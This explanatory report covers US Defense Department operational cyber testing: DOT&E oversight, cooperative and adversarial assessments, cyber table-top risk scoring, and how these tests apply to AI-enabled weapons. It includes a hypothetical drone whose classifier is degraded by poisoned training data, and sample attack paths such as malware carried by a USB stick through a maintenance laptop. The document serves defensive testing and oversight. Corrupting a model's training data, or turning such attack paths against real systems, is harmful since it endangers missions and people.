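# Pentagon operational cyber tests and their extension to AI-enabled weapons

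## Operational testing and the cyber test requirement

In operational testing, the kind of people who will use a military system try it under conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. In the United States, the armed services run these tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a civilian Pentagon official, approves the plans for the most important ones and reports on the results to the Secretary and Congress. DOT&E also refers to the Director's office.

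Since 2014 the Director has required most weapons under that oversight to go through two cyber tests. In the cooperative assessment, testers search for weaknesses with the help of the office buying the system. In the adversarial assessment, a team playing an enemy attacks a unit using the system. Both tests date from when few weapons contained machine-learning models, whose behaviour comes from data rather than written instructions.

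### The Director and the test agencies

According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), Congress created the legal basis for operational testing in 1983, in what are now sections 139, 4171 and 4231 of title 10 of the US Code, and added section 4172 in 1986. Section 139 establishes the post of Director. Under section 4171, a major programme cannot go beyond low-rate initial production until it has completed an initial operational test, which cannot start until the Director has approved the plan in writing. Section 4172, the live fire law, requires realistic survivability and lethality testing before full production of major munitions and of major systems that protect their users in combat.

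The President appoints the Director with the Senate's consent. Section 139 calls for the Director to be chosen "without regard to political affiliation and solely on the basis of fitness", as quoted in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Amy Henninger*. Amy Henninger took office on 23 March 2026, according to DOT&E's *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*. Carroll Quade had been performing the Director's duties before that.

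The Director's influence comes from the power to reject test plans and the right to report independently, since the office does not buy weapons or run most of the tests. In fiscal 2025, according to the annual report, DOT&E approved 28 test strategies and master plans and 87 individual test plans, and published 43 reports. It rejected one master plan and one test plan, both because the programme had not set aside enough resources to validate its simulations. Approvals often came with conditions. A common one concerned survivability plans that did not cover all the connected systems or all the non-kinetic threats, which include cyber attack.

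Operational test agencies plan and run the tests. Each military department has at least one, and each agency reports directly to its service chief, outside the chain of command of the programme manager buying the weapon. They include the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force, the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center and the Marine Corps Operational Test and Evaluation Activity. The Joint Interoperability Test Command does similar work for systems that several services share.

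Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that the office had removed all its public reports from its website, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross had objected by letter in August.

### The oversight list

The Director's powers apply to the systems on the office's oversight list, which held 173 systems on 30 September 2025. The office can list a programme if it exceeds, or may eventually exceed, the spending threshold for a major programme, if Congress or the Department takes a strong interest in it, or if it provides or enables a critical warfighting capability. A militarily significant change to an existing weapon also qualifies. The Director manages the list jointly with the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who uses it to oversee developmental testing.

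Many newer weapons are not on the Director's oversight list. The "middle tier of acquisition" is a fast route to the field that skips some of the usual steps. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026), citing an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the Director oversaw 15 of its roughly 110 programmes in February 2026. The audit, *Weapon Systems Testing* (GAO, 2026), also found that a 2025 reorganisation had reduced the capacity of the Director's office to oversee the programmes it does follow. The service must still test a weapon that is not on the list, but the Director neither approves the plan nor reports on the outcome.

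### Developmental testing and the authorization to operate

Systems also undergo two earlier kinds of scrutiny, which programme offices have tried to pass off as substitutes for an operational cyber test.

Engineers from the contractor and the government use developmental testing to measure progress against technical requirements and to find faults while they are still cheap to fix. For cybersecurity, testers check whether the system can prevent, detect, diagnose, report and recover from an attack, usually in repeated rounds of testing and fixing. In an operational test, ordinary users and their cyber defenders carry out a mission with a version of the system representative of what will be fielded. A radio can meet its entire specification and still fail an operational test because its operators do not notice that someone has altered the messages.

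An authorization to operate is a management decision to accept the security risk of running an information system. Under the Risk Management Framework, the Department's process for handling that risk, a designated official makes the decision after reviewing evidence on the system's security controls, such as access rights, patching, audit logs and backups. The review does not require testing the system against an attacker or during a mission.

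A speaker at a June 2021 meeting of the defence industry association NDIA (2021) listed excuses that the operational test agencies had collected from programmes. Programmes said, for example, that they already had their authorization, that the Director's memorandum did not apply because they were not under the Director's oversight, and that only a guidebook governed developmental cyber testing. The last two claims were partly true at the time, and later policy changes are relevant to both.

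### The four verdicts

The Director summarizes a system under four headings. The current definitions come from Department of Defense Instruction 5000.98, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024).

*Operational effectiveness* is how well a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions in a contested environment. The verdict applies to the unit, so training, tactics and operator behaviour all count.

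*Operational suitability* is how well the forces can put the system into the field and keep it there. It covers reliability, maintenance, safety, logistics, training and how well people can work with the system.

*Survivability* is the degree to which a system and its users can survive an engagement and resume the mission. Testers divide it into susceptibility (whether the enemy can find and engage the system), vulnerability (what happens after a hit) and recoverability (how much of the system can be restored, and how fast). These terms were originally used for missiles and shells. The Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) applies them to cyber attack under the labels "prevent", "mitigate" and "recover". For instance, a defender who spots an intruder at the boundary lowers susceptibility, and a crew that can rebuild a corrupted mission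 computer in ten minutes improves recoverability.

*Lethality* is the degree to which a weapon can destroy, disrupt or degrade the functions that its target needs. The definition covers offensive cyber tools as well as warheads.

The annual report gives the following tallies for the first three. Systems that the Director judged only partly successful count as failures here.

| Verdict | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2016–2024 |
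|---|---|---|
| Operationally effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Operationally suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

Twelve systems are too few to show that survivability is improving. DOT&E attributed the other six systems' shortfalls primarily to vulnerabilities in contested cyberspace. Testers also used cyber threats more often than any other non-kinetic threat, ahead of electromagnetic attack (including jamming) and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The office published 28 evaluations that year, and in ten of them it lacked the data for at least one verdict.

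### From the 2014 memorandum to the 2024 manuals

The two-phase rule began as a memorandum, DOT&E's *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2014), which replaced an older six-step process. J. Michael Gilmore, then the Director, sent it to the heads of the test agencies on 1 August 2014. He argued that cyber attack had become as real a threat as the missiles, artillery and electronic warfare that testers had portrayed for decades, and told the agencies to treat it with the same rigour.

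The requirement called for some cyber testing of every system on the oversight list that could send or receive digital information, even if only through a USB stick. Systems with a two-way data connection to any outside network, direct or indirect, had to go through both phases. For other systems, the test agency proposed a level of testing and the Director decided case by case. Where software changed often, the agency had to assess the risk at each delivery and propose how much to retest.

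Gilmore also rejected the authorization argument by making the requirement separate from any certification or accreditation. The Director was to use the results in judging effectiveness, suitability and survivability, which gave a cyber failure the same standing as a failure of range or accuracy. The procedures were optional for systems not on the oversight list, but Gilmore encouraged agencies to apply them to everything they tested.

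On 3 April 2018 the office replaced this text with a second memorandum of the same name, DOT&E's *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2018). The new version kept the two phases and incorporated material from separate documents, including the rules for certifying cyber red teams and a 2015 procedure for testing financial systems against fraud. In the planning guidance that followed, DOT&E's *Cybersecurity OT&E*, the office told agencies to look for attack paths and the loss of critical operational capability as well as vulnerabilities, and advised that "an advanced cyber threat is appropriate for all systems".

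The 2018 memorandum remained in force until 9 December 2024, when the Department put DoD Instruction 5000.98 and a set of manuals into effect. One of the manuals, DoD Manual 5000.99 on survivability and lethality testing, incorporated and cancelled the memorandum and three others. Cyber attack no longer had separate guidance and became one of several threats covered by a single "full spectrum" survivability scheme, alongside kinetic weapons, electromagnetic attack and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards.

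Both cooperative and adversarial tests remained after the merger. The Department of Defense's list of activities marked cooperative testing for repetition at each acquisition decision. Whether adversarial tests are repeated depends on the acquisition route, so a programme on a fast route may undergo them less often than cooperative tests.

Moving the rule from a memorandum to an instruction also extended it to more systems. The memorandum, addressed to test agencies, covered the systems on the Director's list. The instruction applies to all systems the Department buys through its acquisition system, including secret special access programmes, so a programme manager can no longer cite a system's absence from the list as a reason to skip operational testing entirely.

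### What is in force in December 2026

| Document | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| DoD Instruction 5000.98 | December 2024 | Policy for operational and live fire testing |
| DoD Manual 5000.99 | December 2024 | Survivability and lethality testing, cyber included |
| DoD Manual 5000.101 | December 2024 | Operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems |
| Cyber Operational Test and Evaluation Guidebook (interim) | February 2025 | Working guidance for operational cyber tests |
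| Cyber developmental test guidebook, version 3 | June 2025 | Working guidance for developmental cyber tests |
| DoW Manual 5000.103 | February 2026 | Procedures for developmental cyber tests |

Guidebooks are advisory, unlike instructions and manuals, which are binding. The "interim" label on the operational guidebook suggests that a successor will follow, and officials have long had one in mind. In June 2023, staff from the developmental and operational test offices presented a common approach to cyber testing in a webinar for CSIAC (2023), the Department's cybersecurity information centre. Two years later, a briefing for CSIAC (2025) still listed an online guidebook covering all cyber testing under "future", while the developmental side had just published a new edition of its own guidebook. No public announcement since then shows that joint guidance has replaced the interim guidebook.

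Developmental cyber testing now has a binding manual, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), which took effect on 25 February 2026. This addresses an old complaint that such testing had only a guidebook behind it. The manual covers almost everything, from science projects that may one day become part of a weapon to fielded systems undergoing changes. Test teams must be independent of the developers. Military departments and agencies must also require developmental cyber testing before every authorization decision under the Risk Management Framework. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) notes that this includes decisions on an interim authority to test. An official who signs an authorization should therefore have results from an attempt to break the system as well as a list of controls.

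The manual leaves the requirement for operational tests in place. Its drafters stated that developmental cyber testing does not replace operational or survivability testing, but operational testers should receive better data earlier and can plan their own work around it.

A larger revision is pending. In its March 2026 annual report, the Director's office promised to "reexamine and overhaul T&E policy, guidance, and manuals" to support the Secretary's drive for faster acquisition. As of that month, according to GAO, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering planned to finish revising the test policies with the Director by the end of 2026.

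There is no public sign that the overhaul has yet changed DoD Manuals 5000.99 or 5000.101, though the evidence is limited. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* shows no successor to Instruction 5000.98 up to April 2026, but it also omits the February 2026 cyber manual, so a missing entry is weak evidence. The one later issuance on a similar subject, the Department of War's *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), took effect in July and replaced only its 2022 predecessor. The December 2024 manuals probably still apply, with a replacement due at any time if the Department keeps to its schedule.

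### Trained models and AI-enabled weapons

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. If a missile-warning program sounds an alarm whenever a signal exceeds a certain strength, someone chose that threshold, and a tester can find the line of code that sets it.

A machine-learning model gets its rules another way. It is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. One can write it as $f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the input, say the pixels of an image, and $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. Developers start with weights that are more or less arbitrary and a collection of $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with the answer they want, $y_i$: this picture shows a tank, that one a lorry. Training is the search for weights that make the average error small,

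$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures how far an answer is from the right one. A computer feeds in examples, measures the error, nudges each weight in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this a vast number of times. Some models learn from data without human labels, or from rewards in a simulator, but there too the process adjusts weights to improve a score.

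Using a trained model, which engineers call inference, is a separate stage from training. The model's weights normally stay fixed while it processes a new input and produces an answer. Training may take weeks in a data centre and use data from many suppliers, while inference may take milliseconds on a processor inside a drone. An attacker can therefore try to corrupt the model long before the weapon exists, by tampering with the training examples, or try to mislead it in the field with a doctored input.

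The finished weights are a long file of numbers, and a tester cannot learn from reading them what the model will do with an image unlike those in its training data. The tester can learn little from the surrounding program either. Developers can change what the weapon recognises by retraining the model on new data, without changing the other software. The data pipeline, which is the set of steps and systems that collect, label, store and deliver the data, shapes the weapon's behaviour as source code does in a conventional system.

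For these tests, a weapon is AI-enabled when a trained model performs a function the mission depends on. The model might pick out vehicles in a video feed, sort radar tracks, steer without satellite navigation or recommend a target to an operator. Autonomy is a separate property. An old homing torpedo chooses its own course without a trained model, while an image classifier may only draw boxes on a screen for a human analyst. Some official definitions of AI also include hand-written rules, which testers can examine by established methods.

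The Department of Defense has written separate guidance for testing AI-enabled systems: the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) for developmental testers and DoD Manual 5000.101 for operational testers. The general instruction also lists "AI-based threats" among those that testers should portray where relevant. That phrase refers to an enemy who uses AI, so it can apply to tests of weapons that contain no AI model.

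## Mission-based risk assessment and the measurement of mission effects

A warship or an aircraft has far more computers, data links and maintenance ports than a test team has time to attack. Testers have to choose their targets beforehand and afterwards show why a successful break-in matters. A stolen password on a ship's network might do no harm, or it might leave the ship unable to fire.

The Department requires programmes to guide that choice with a mission-based cyber risk assessment, which starts from what a unit has to accomplish and works back to the parts an attacker could use to stop it. *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*, from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, lists the assessment among six recurring activities in planning developmental cyber tests. The assessment uses the results of the other five: the cyber requirements, the threat assessment,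 the criticality analysis, earlier test results, and a description of the attack surface (all the points where an attacker could get in, cause an effect or take data out).

The Department of War's manual on developmental cyber testing sets minimum requirements for mission-based risk assessments but lets each programme choose its method. Assessors need the system's design and critical functions, current threat intelligence, the attack surface, known vulnerabilities, any earlier assessments and test results, the incident response plan, and a mission with a scenario. They must trace attack paths, assess the risk each exploit poses to the mission, and wargame the attacks with attackers, operators and design engineers. They must also update the assessment when the design, the environment or the threat changes.

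### From a mission to a ranked list of attacks

The best-documented public method is the cyber table top, a discussion exercise in which one team describes attacks and another works out how those attacks would affect its mission. The Department of War's *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) uses the fictional example of a drone unit that must watch a terrorist camp for 24 hours and send live surveillance to allied forces, because a leader may visit. Two drones take turns, each spending up to six hours over the camp. The opposing team tries to stop the unit from getting useful video of the leader.

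The assessors first specify the details of the mission, since these determine how much damage an attack would do. Only two of the unit's four drones are working, and a drone that breaks down takes 18 hours to repair. A false fault report that grounds one aircraft would therefore open a gap in the surveillance, whereas with four working drones it might only create extra work for the maintenance crew.

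**Critical functions and data.** Next they break the mission into tasks, from flight planning to maintenance between sorties, and pick out the essential ones. They then list the functions and data each essential task needs. In the Mordor case, the list would include navigation, control of the aircraft and the video.

**Components.** The assessors then find the hardware and software behind each critical function, such as a controller or a database. The *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2025), from the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force (OPTEVFOR), advises testers to look for Ethernet connections, network switches and USB ports. It also advises them to look for words like "processor", "controller" and "terminal" in a system description, which often point to an embedded computer, and to consider outside equipment that connects to the system, such as maintenance laptops.

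An attack path is the series of steps from the attacker's first foothold to the harm to the mission. In the drone example, one path could begin with an infected USB stick that puts malware on a maintenance laptop. The laptop passes the malware to the drone between flights, the malware alters the surveillance data stored on board, and the ground station receives false intelligence. Participants score the early steps of gaining access and moving between components separately from the final effect, because those steps do not harm the mission by themselves.

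**Consequence.** The operational team gives each effect a score from 1 to 5. The guide includes this sample scale, which each exercise is supposed to adapt:

| Score | Mission capability left | Delay to the mission | Loss of system function | Data lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | Over 2.5 hours | Severe or total | Classified |
| 4 | None to partial | 1 to 2.5 hours | Major | Controlled unclassified, or new technology |
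| 3 | Partial | 30 minutes to 1 hour | Partial | Controlled unclassified |
| 2 | Partial to full | 5 to 30 minutes | Marginal | Public |
| 1 | Full | Under 5 minutes | None | None |

The leader of the attacking team also scores likelihood from 1 to 5, based on how much effort the attack would take and how likely it is to work. The score leaves out whether an enemy would want to try, so it is not the probability of an attack. The team may adjust the score for how hard it is to get access. If it doesn't, an attack can score high because its last step is easy, even though hardly anyone could get the access needed to attempt it.

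To rank the attacks, an analyst plots them on a five-by-five grid of likelihood against consequence. The group then recommends what to do about each one. In the drone example, the group recommends testing the maintenance-laptop attack and fitting defences against false GPS signals. It accepts the risk that a fake email could trick an operator into giving away a password. It also wants more analysis of whether an attacker could move from the drone's onboard computer to its navigation system.

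### The participants and the handover to testers

A cyber table top has three teams. The control team runs the exercise and settles disputes. The operational team consists of people who will use, defend and maintain the system, along with engineers who know how it works. The attacking team usually has four to eight members, such as penetration testers and specialists in offensive cyber operations. The Department of War considers the attacking team's leader the most important person in the exercise and wants someone who has done it before.

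Participants talk through an attack without touching the real system. The attackers describe what they would do, the engineers correct the attackers' technical assumptions, and the operators explain what they would notice and how they would respond. Over the next 30 to 60 days, a smaller group turns the notes into scores and recommendations, usually in three meetings of up to three days each. The method is cheap compared with others and can reveal unexpected problems. In some of the earliest exercises, participants identified portable USB drives as a threat that the programmes had not considered.

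The test teams receive written attack scenarios, a ranked list of possible vulnerabilities and suggested tests. In the cooperative assessment, they can check whether the suspected weaknesses exist, such as whether the laptop can write to the drone's storage. In the adversarial assessment, they can use the same scenario to see what happens when the crew does not know the attack is coming.

The assessment can also narrow the tests, which is useful when money is short. But if the participants overlooked an attack path, testers who follow their list will overlook it too. The Department of War therefore requires that the results "inform, and not limit, future testing". OPTEVFOR allows a relevant table top to reduce the scope of an operational test, but not to replace it.

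### Weaknesses of the table top

The scores are opinions that a group has agreed on. Attackers may raise or lower a likelihood after hearing the operators describe their defences, which the guide calls a "subjective upgrade or downgrade". The guide also notes that the longer the operational team takes to settle its consequence scale, the more likely it is to inflate or deflate the scores to suit what it already believes. Writing down the reasons for each score makes the score easier to challenge but does not make it a measurement.

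The grid also has problems. A 4 is not twice as bad as a 2, and on the sample scale a 29-minute delay scores lower than a 31-minute one. The scale also gives a 5 to both the loss of a classified file and a three-hour delay, though a commander in battle would probably care much more about the delay.

The people taking part in the analysis also have stakes in its outcome. The Department of War lists among the common difficulties engineers who insist that their design is invulnerable, operators who dismiss attacks as implausible and participants with agendas of their own. The analysis is complete only when the programme has agreed to the findings. That makes the programme more likely to act on them, but it also gives the office buying the weapon a say in how serious its risks appear, which the independence of the operational test agencies is meant to prevent.

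Threat information is often sparse or old. Intelligence staff may have little on a particular system, and a request for more usually means starting new work. When nothing suitable arrives in time, the team may assume a highly capable enemy with the resources of a state. The method can cope with this fairly well because its main purpose is to find what an enemy could attack, regardless of what analysts think a particular enemy is planning. But a likelihood score based on an assumed enemy is weak evidence about any real one.

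A mission-based risk assessment can be out of date by the time the test begins. OPTEVFOR starts planning a cyber test at least nine months ahead, and may need more than twelve for a ship or a global communications network. An assessment made at the start of planning could be a year old when the test attack begins, and both the software and the enemy's methods may have changed. Reusing old scenarios, which the Department wants to encourage, carries the same risk. One candidate for a shared library labels every attack using version 11.3 of ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, so techniques added in later versions have no label there.

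A table top produces a representative set of attacks rather than a complete list, and by the second analysis meeting participants are supposed to avoid adding new ones. A blank cell on the grid may mean that no such risk exists or that nobody thought of it.

### Other methods

The Air Force has its own method, the Mission-Based Risk Assessment Process for Cyber. Its operational test centre, AFOTEC, presented the method in a session titled *USAF Mission-Based Risk Assessment Process for Cyber* as a way to inform requirements, engineering and risk assessments, and said it could also be applied to business systems. Pentagon slides for the June 2021 NDIA meeting listed a mission risk assessment process for cyber and the cyber table top as two ways to meet the requirement, and described such assessments as essential for deciding what to test.

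The Navy's operational testers also have their own analysis, called mission-based test design. They divide each mission into subtasks and link these to performance measures, so the consequences of an attack are already in units that a test can measure. Because the test agency owns the analysis, it is less exposed to pressure from the programme. Its weakness is that testers first choose the list of critical components for suitability, which covers reliability and maintenance. A part that never breaks down but is easy to attack through could be missing until the cyber specialists revise the list. The analysis also needs detailed system documents, and their late delivery has historically been the biggest cause of delay in test planning, according to OPTEVFOR.

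*Cyber Risk to Mission Analysis* (Alberts and McEver, 2025) starts from the military's growing dependence on networks and the harm to a mission when a capability is not available as expected. The method covers hazards as well as threats, which is useful because a crew that loses its video link has the same problem whether an enemy or a bad software update caused the loss.

It is hard to say from public evidence which method finds the most. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, compared the Department's methods in 2017 and 2020, but the Department has not published either review because some of the services' methods have restricted distribution.

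### Measuring a mission effect

Breaking into a computer is only the first step toward a mission effect. Suppose a tester takes over the maintenance laptop and alters a file on the drone. The ground station then shows old video as if it were live, and the unit misses the visitor. Only the last of these events is a mission effect. An alert operator could prevent it by noticing that the shadows in the video point the wrong way, and a second camera could also prevent it. Participants in a table top must therefore record what operators would see and do as well as what would happen to the machine.

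The response to an attack can do damage too. If the crew shuts down the ground station for three hours to reload clean software, the mission loses three hours of surveillance, even if the malware itself did nothing.

Direct measurement gives the strongest evidence. Testers have a crew carry out the mission with and without the cyberattack and compare the results using the measures they already use to judge effectiveness, such as targets found, time to report or missions completed. OPTEVFOR encourages this by matching the questions in its cyber evaluation to those in its effectiveness evaluation. Testers can then describe a cyber failure as fewer targets hit or later reports, which a commander can compare with the effects of jamming or bad weather.

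Before a cyber test, the Department of War has developmental test teams measure the system's normal performance as a baseline for comparison. This step may include a search for intruders already in the system, because testers could otherwise be comparing one compromised system with another.

Direct measurement has practical limits. Trials are expensive, and testers cannot crash a crewed aircraft to see whether an attack would work. When they cannot carry out an attack in full, they may use a white card, which is a simulated event, in its place. The results also apply only to the conditions of the test, which may not include the enemy's best attack or the worst weather.

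Expert estimates can fill some of the gaps. An experienced pilot can say what a crew would probably do if its map froze during an approach, without anyone risking an aircraft. These estimates are most credible when they concern something the expert has experienced, and much weaker for an unfamiliar attack or a chain of uncertain events. Experts may also be too confident that a crew would notice the problem, because they already know it exists.

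**Cyber ranges and simulations** let testers use destructive attacks and repeat them many times. A cyber range is an isolated network built for such testing. OPTEVFOR accepts ranges, laboratories and simulations only after testers have exhausted the options for testing in the operational environment. It warns that a laboratory may contain a vulnerability that the fielded system does not have, or lack one that it does. If the cooperative assessment takes place in a laboratory and the adversarial assessment on a ship, the team must spend time on the ship checking its earlier findings before it can go on.

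How much to trust a laboratory test depends on how closely the laboratory matches the real system. The programme must provide a comparison of the two that covers hardware, software versions, connections and data flows. OPTEVFOR decides whether to accredit the laboratory for the test after the test is finished but before it signs the final report. The test plan must record the use of a laboratory as a limitation. The limitation may be minor if the match is nearly exact and a test on the real system will follow. If the differences are wide and there will be no later test, it is at least major.

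People are the hardest part to reproduce in a laboratory. A sailor there knows that no ship will sink, and may have little to do besides watch the screen. OPTEVFOR accepts that a test done entirely in a laboratory may not support a conclusion about survivability. Tests on a range can show convincingly that malware disables a mission computer, but they are much less reliable for judging whether a tired crew would notice in time and recover.

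### An armed drone with a compromised classifier

Consider a hypothetical armed drone that has to do four things: detect a vehicle, classify it correctly, relay the result to an operator and engage the target. The mission succeeds only if all four steps work. The detection step succeeds 90% of the time, classification 85%, relay 95% and engagement 90%. If the steps are independent, the chance of mission success is

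$$0.90\times0.85\times0.95\times0.90\approx0.65.$$

Now suppose an attacker corrupts the data used to train the classifier, and its success rate falls to 40%. With the other steps unchanged, the chance of success is

$$0.90\times0.40\times0.95\times0.90\approx0.31.$$

Mission success falls by slightly more than half, in proportion to the fall in classification. The same proportional loss in the relay would have reduced mission success by the same amount, so testers have no reason, based on this calculation, to prefer attacking the trained model. They should target whichever step an enemy could degrade most easily.

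The calculation is a prediction, and the testers want to check it. They fly 20 trials without the attack and 20 with it, and count 13 and 6 successes. These are close to the predicted rates, but with so few trials luck plays a large part. A confidence interval shows how large. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples than the simplest textbook formula, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

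where $\hat p$ is the observed share of successes, $n$ is the number of trials and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

| Condition | Predicted success | Successes in 20 trials | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.65 | 13 | 0.43 to 0.82 |
| Classifier attacked | 0.31 | 6 | 0.15 to 0.52 |

### What 20 trials can show

The two intervals overlap between 0.43 and 0.52, but overlap is a poor test of whether the attack made a difference. It is better to look at the difference itself, which is 0.35. Combining the two Wilson intervals by a standard method gives a 95% interval for the difference of about 0.04 to 0.58, which just excludes zero. By Fisher's exact test, another common method for small samples, the chance of a gap at least this large is about 6% if the attack had no effect, just above the usual 5% threshold.

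The attack probably hurts the mission, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The unit might lose one mission in 25 to the attack, or more than half. Testers also cannot conclude from these trials that the drone meets a requirement of, say, 60% success without an attack, because the true rate could be as low as 43%.

More trials would help, but detecting smaller drops takes many more of them. The testers would need a little over 30 trials in each condition to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the predicted drop from 0.65 to 0.31 at the 5% level. They would need about 170 in each condition to have the same chance of detecting a drop from 0.65 to 0.50, which would still matter a great deal in a war.

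Recording each step separately is a cheaper way to learn more, since a single flight might pass dozens of vehicles and each one gives the classifier a chance. Suppose the classifier has 20 chances in each condition and gets 17 right without the attack and 8 with it. The intervals are about 0.64 to 0.95 and 0.22 to 0.61, which do not overlap. This is good evidence that the attack damaged the classifier, but the testers still need the mission results to learn whether the crew could work around the damage.

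All these figures assume that the trials are independent and have the same chance of success. Twenty passes over the same lorry in the same field are closer to one trial repeated 20 times than to 20 independent trials. The intervals would be just as narrow, but they would be a poor guide to performance against other vehicles or in other places.

The figure of 0.31 also applies only once the attacker has gained access and corrupted the classifier. If that happened in half of all missions, the overall success rate would be about 0.48. The likelihood score from a table top is not a measure of how often that would happen, because a 3 on a five-point scale does not mean 50% or any other percentage.

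### Where the independence assumption fails

Multiplying the four rates is valid if each one comes from cases where the earlier steps succeeded, under the same conditions. In practice the rates may come from separate tests, with the camera tested in a laboratory, the data link on a radio range and the weapon on a firing range. In a briefing for the Director's office, Brunton says more generally that mission risk depends on how the whole operational environment interacts with the system, and that testers cannot easily add it up from tests of individual requirements.

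Multiplying the steps' average success rates can give the wrong overall rate when weather affects several steps at once. Suppose half the missions take place in clear air, where every step always works, and half in haze, where the four success rates are 0.80, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.80. The averages are the same as before: 0.90, 0.85, 0.95 and 0.90. But the overall success rate is 0.70 instead of 0.65, because the failures all occur in haze. More importantly, the average doesn't show that the drone succeeds every time in clear air but only 40% of the time in haze, and an enemy who knew this would wait for haze.

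An attack can also affect steps other than the one it targets. If operators stop trusting the classifier, they may hesitate even when it is correct and miss the chance to fire. If this lowered engagement from 0.90 to 0.60, mission success would be about 0.21 instead of the predicted 0.31.

The crew may instead limit the damage. If the operators check the video themselves and correct half of the classifier's mistakes, the effective classification rate rises from 0.40 to 0.70 and mission success rises to about 0.54. Checking takes time, though, and a moving target may be gone before they finish. Testers can find out which of these happens only by watching a real crew at work.

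The product also does not distinguish between types of failure. A drone fails its mission if it does not recognise a tank and holds its fire, or if it mistakes an ambulance for a tank and destroys it. Testers who count only successes would score both failures the same, so they need to record wrongful strikes separately.

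## The cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment

The cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment is the first of the two operational cyber tests. Testers use it to find out which attacks would work, which they need to know before they can measure what an attack does to a mission. The crew, the network administrators and the programme's engineers know the testers are there and help them.

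Under DOT&E's 2014 memorandum, the assessment is meant to describe the system's weaknesses as fully as possible in the setting where a unit will use it and, when necessary, to substitute for the reconnaissance an enemy would do before attacking. A hostile state can study a warship's networks for years and buy the same commercial equipment to practise on. A test team has the ship for only a short time, so the programme gives the team what an enemy would have to steal or work out.

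This shortcut limits what the adversarial assessment can show. If the attackers start with information that the programme helped to produce, their success shows what an enemy could do with that information, but not how likely an enemy is to get it. DOT&E accepted this limit and let the attacking team use as many of the cooperative assessment's results as it needed if the team had too little opportunity for its own reconnaissance, or if the test had to cover every critical vulnerability.

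### What the testers need beforehand

Before planning a test, the Navy's test force, OPTEVFOR, asks a programme for many documents, including network diagrams with addresses and data flows, software versions and patch levels, firewall settings, removable media ports, the defenders' procedures and the results of all earlier tests. In its guidance on the 2018 procedures, DOT&E also wanted the diagrams to show the protocol on each internal link and any indirect connection, such as a maintenance laptop or a cartridge that carries mission plans to an aircraft.

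As in other operational tests, the equipment and people must be representative, and the Director must approve any differences from the production system before the test begins. The programme also pays for support from engineers who know the system.

Documents are often wrong about details, so OPTEVFOR sends its planner to the site to check the interfaces and architecture. The planner goes through the provisional list of critical components with the engineers and asks what would happen if each one failed, slowed down or gave false information. The planner is usually a cyber specialist who may never have seen the system's mission carried out, so the officer directing the operational test has to explain the mission. OPTEVFOR advises planners to list too many components at this stage rather than too few, and shorten the list later.

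### Insider, nearsider and outsider

Testers try to get in from several starting positions, which differ in how much access the attacker already has.

An **insider** is someone who abuses their permission to use the system. A definition collected by the IT Law Wiki includes users, system administrators, maintenance staff and anyone else with authorised physical access to the components.

A **nearsider** can get physically close to the system but has no permission to use it. A cleaner who can reach a network socket is a nearsider, and so is a visiting contractor with a badge for the room but no password.

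An **outsider** has neither permission nor proximity and must enter through an external connection, such as a radio link or a wider network.

The line between the first two is blurred in practice. One test team's entry in *2023 Cybersecurity Tech Program abstract descriptions* (2023), a conference programme of the International Test and Evaluation Association (ITEA), groups nearsiders with outsiders as unauthorised intruders. OPTEVFOR puts more weight on trust, noting that insider and nearsider attacks both typically need a trusted or semi-trusted person to turn hostile. All three terms describe an attacker's access but not their skill, so an outsider could be a foreign intelligence service and an insider could be a clerk with little technical ability.

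An attacker's starting position affects how serious a weakness is. A console takeover is an urgent problem for the commander if anyone on a connected network can carry it out, but guards and vetting already give some protection if it requires access to a locked compartment and an administrator's password. In judging severity, OPTEVFOR considers the physical barriers, the credentials and specialist knowledge an attacker would need, and whether attack code is publicly available.

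### Scans, break-ins and interviews

The search usually begins with automated scanning. A scanner sends messages to each machine it can reach, identifies the software running on it and compares the responses with a catalogue of known flaws. It can check for thousands of flaws quickly, but it produces false alarms. For example, a scan may flag an old file-sharing program on a display console even though the supplier has repaired the flaw without changing the version number. A tester therefore has to check by hand whether the weakness is real.

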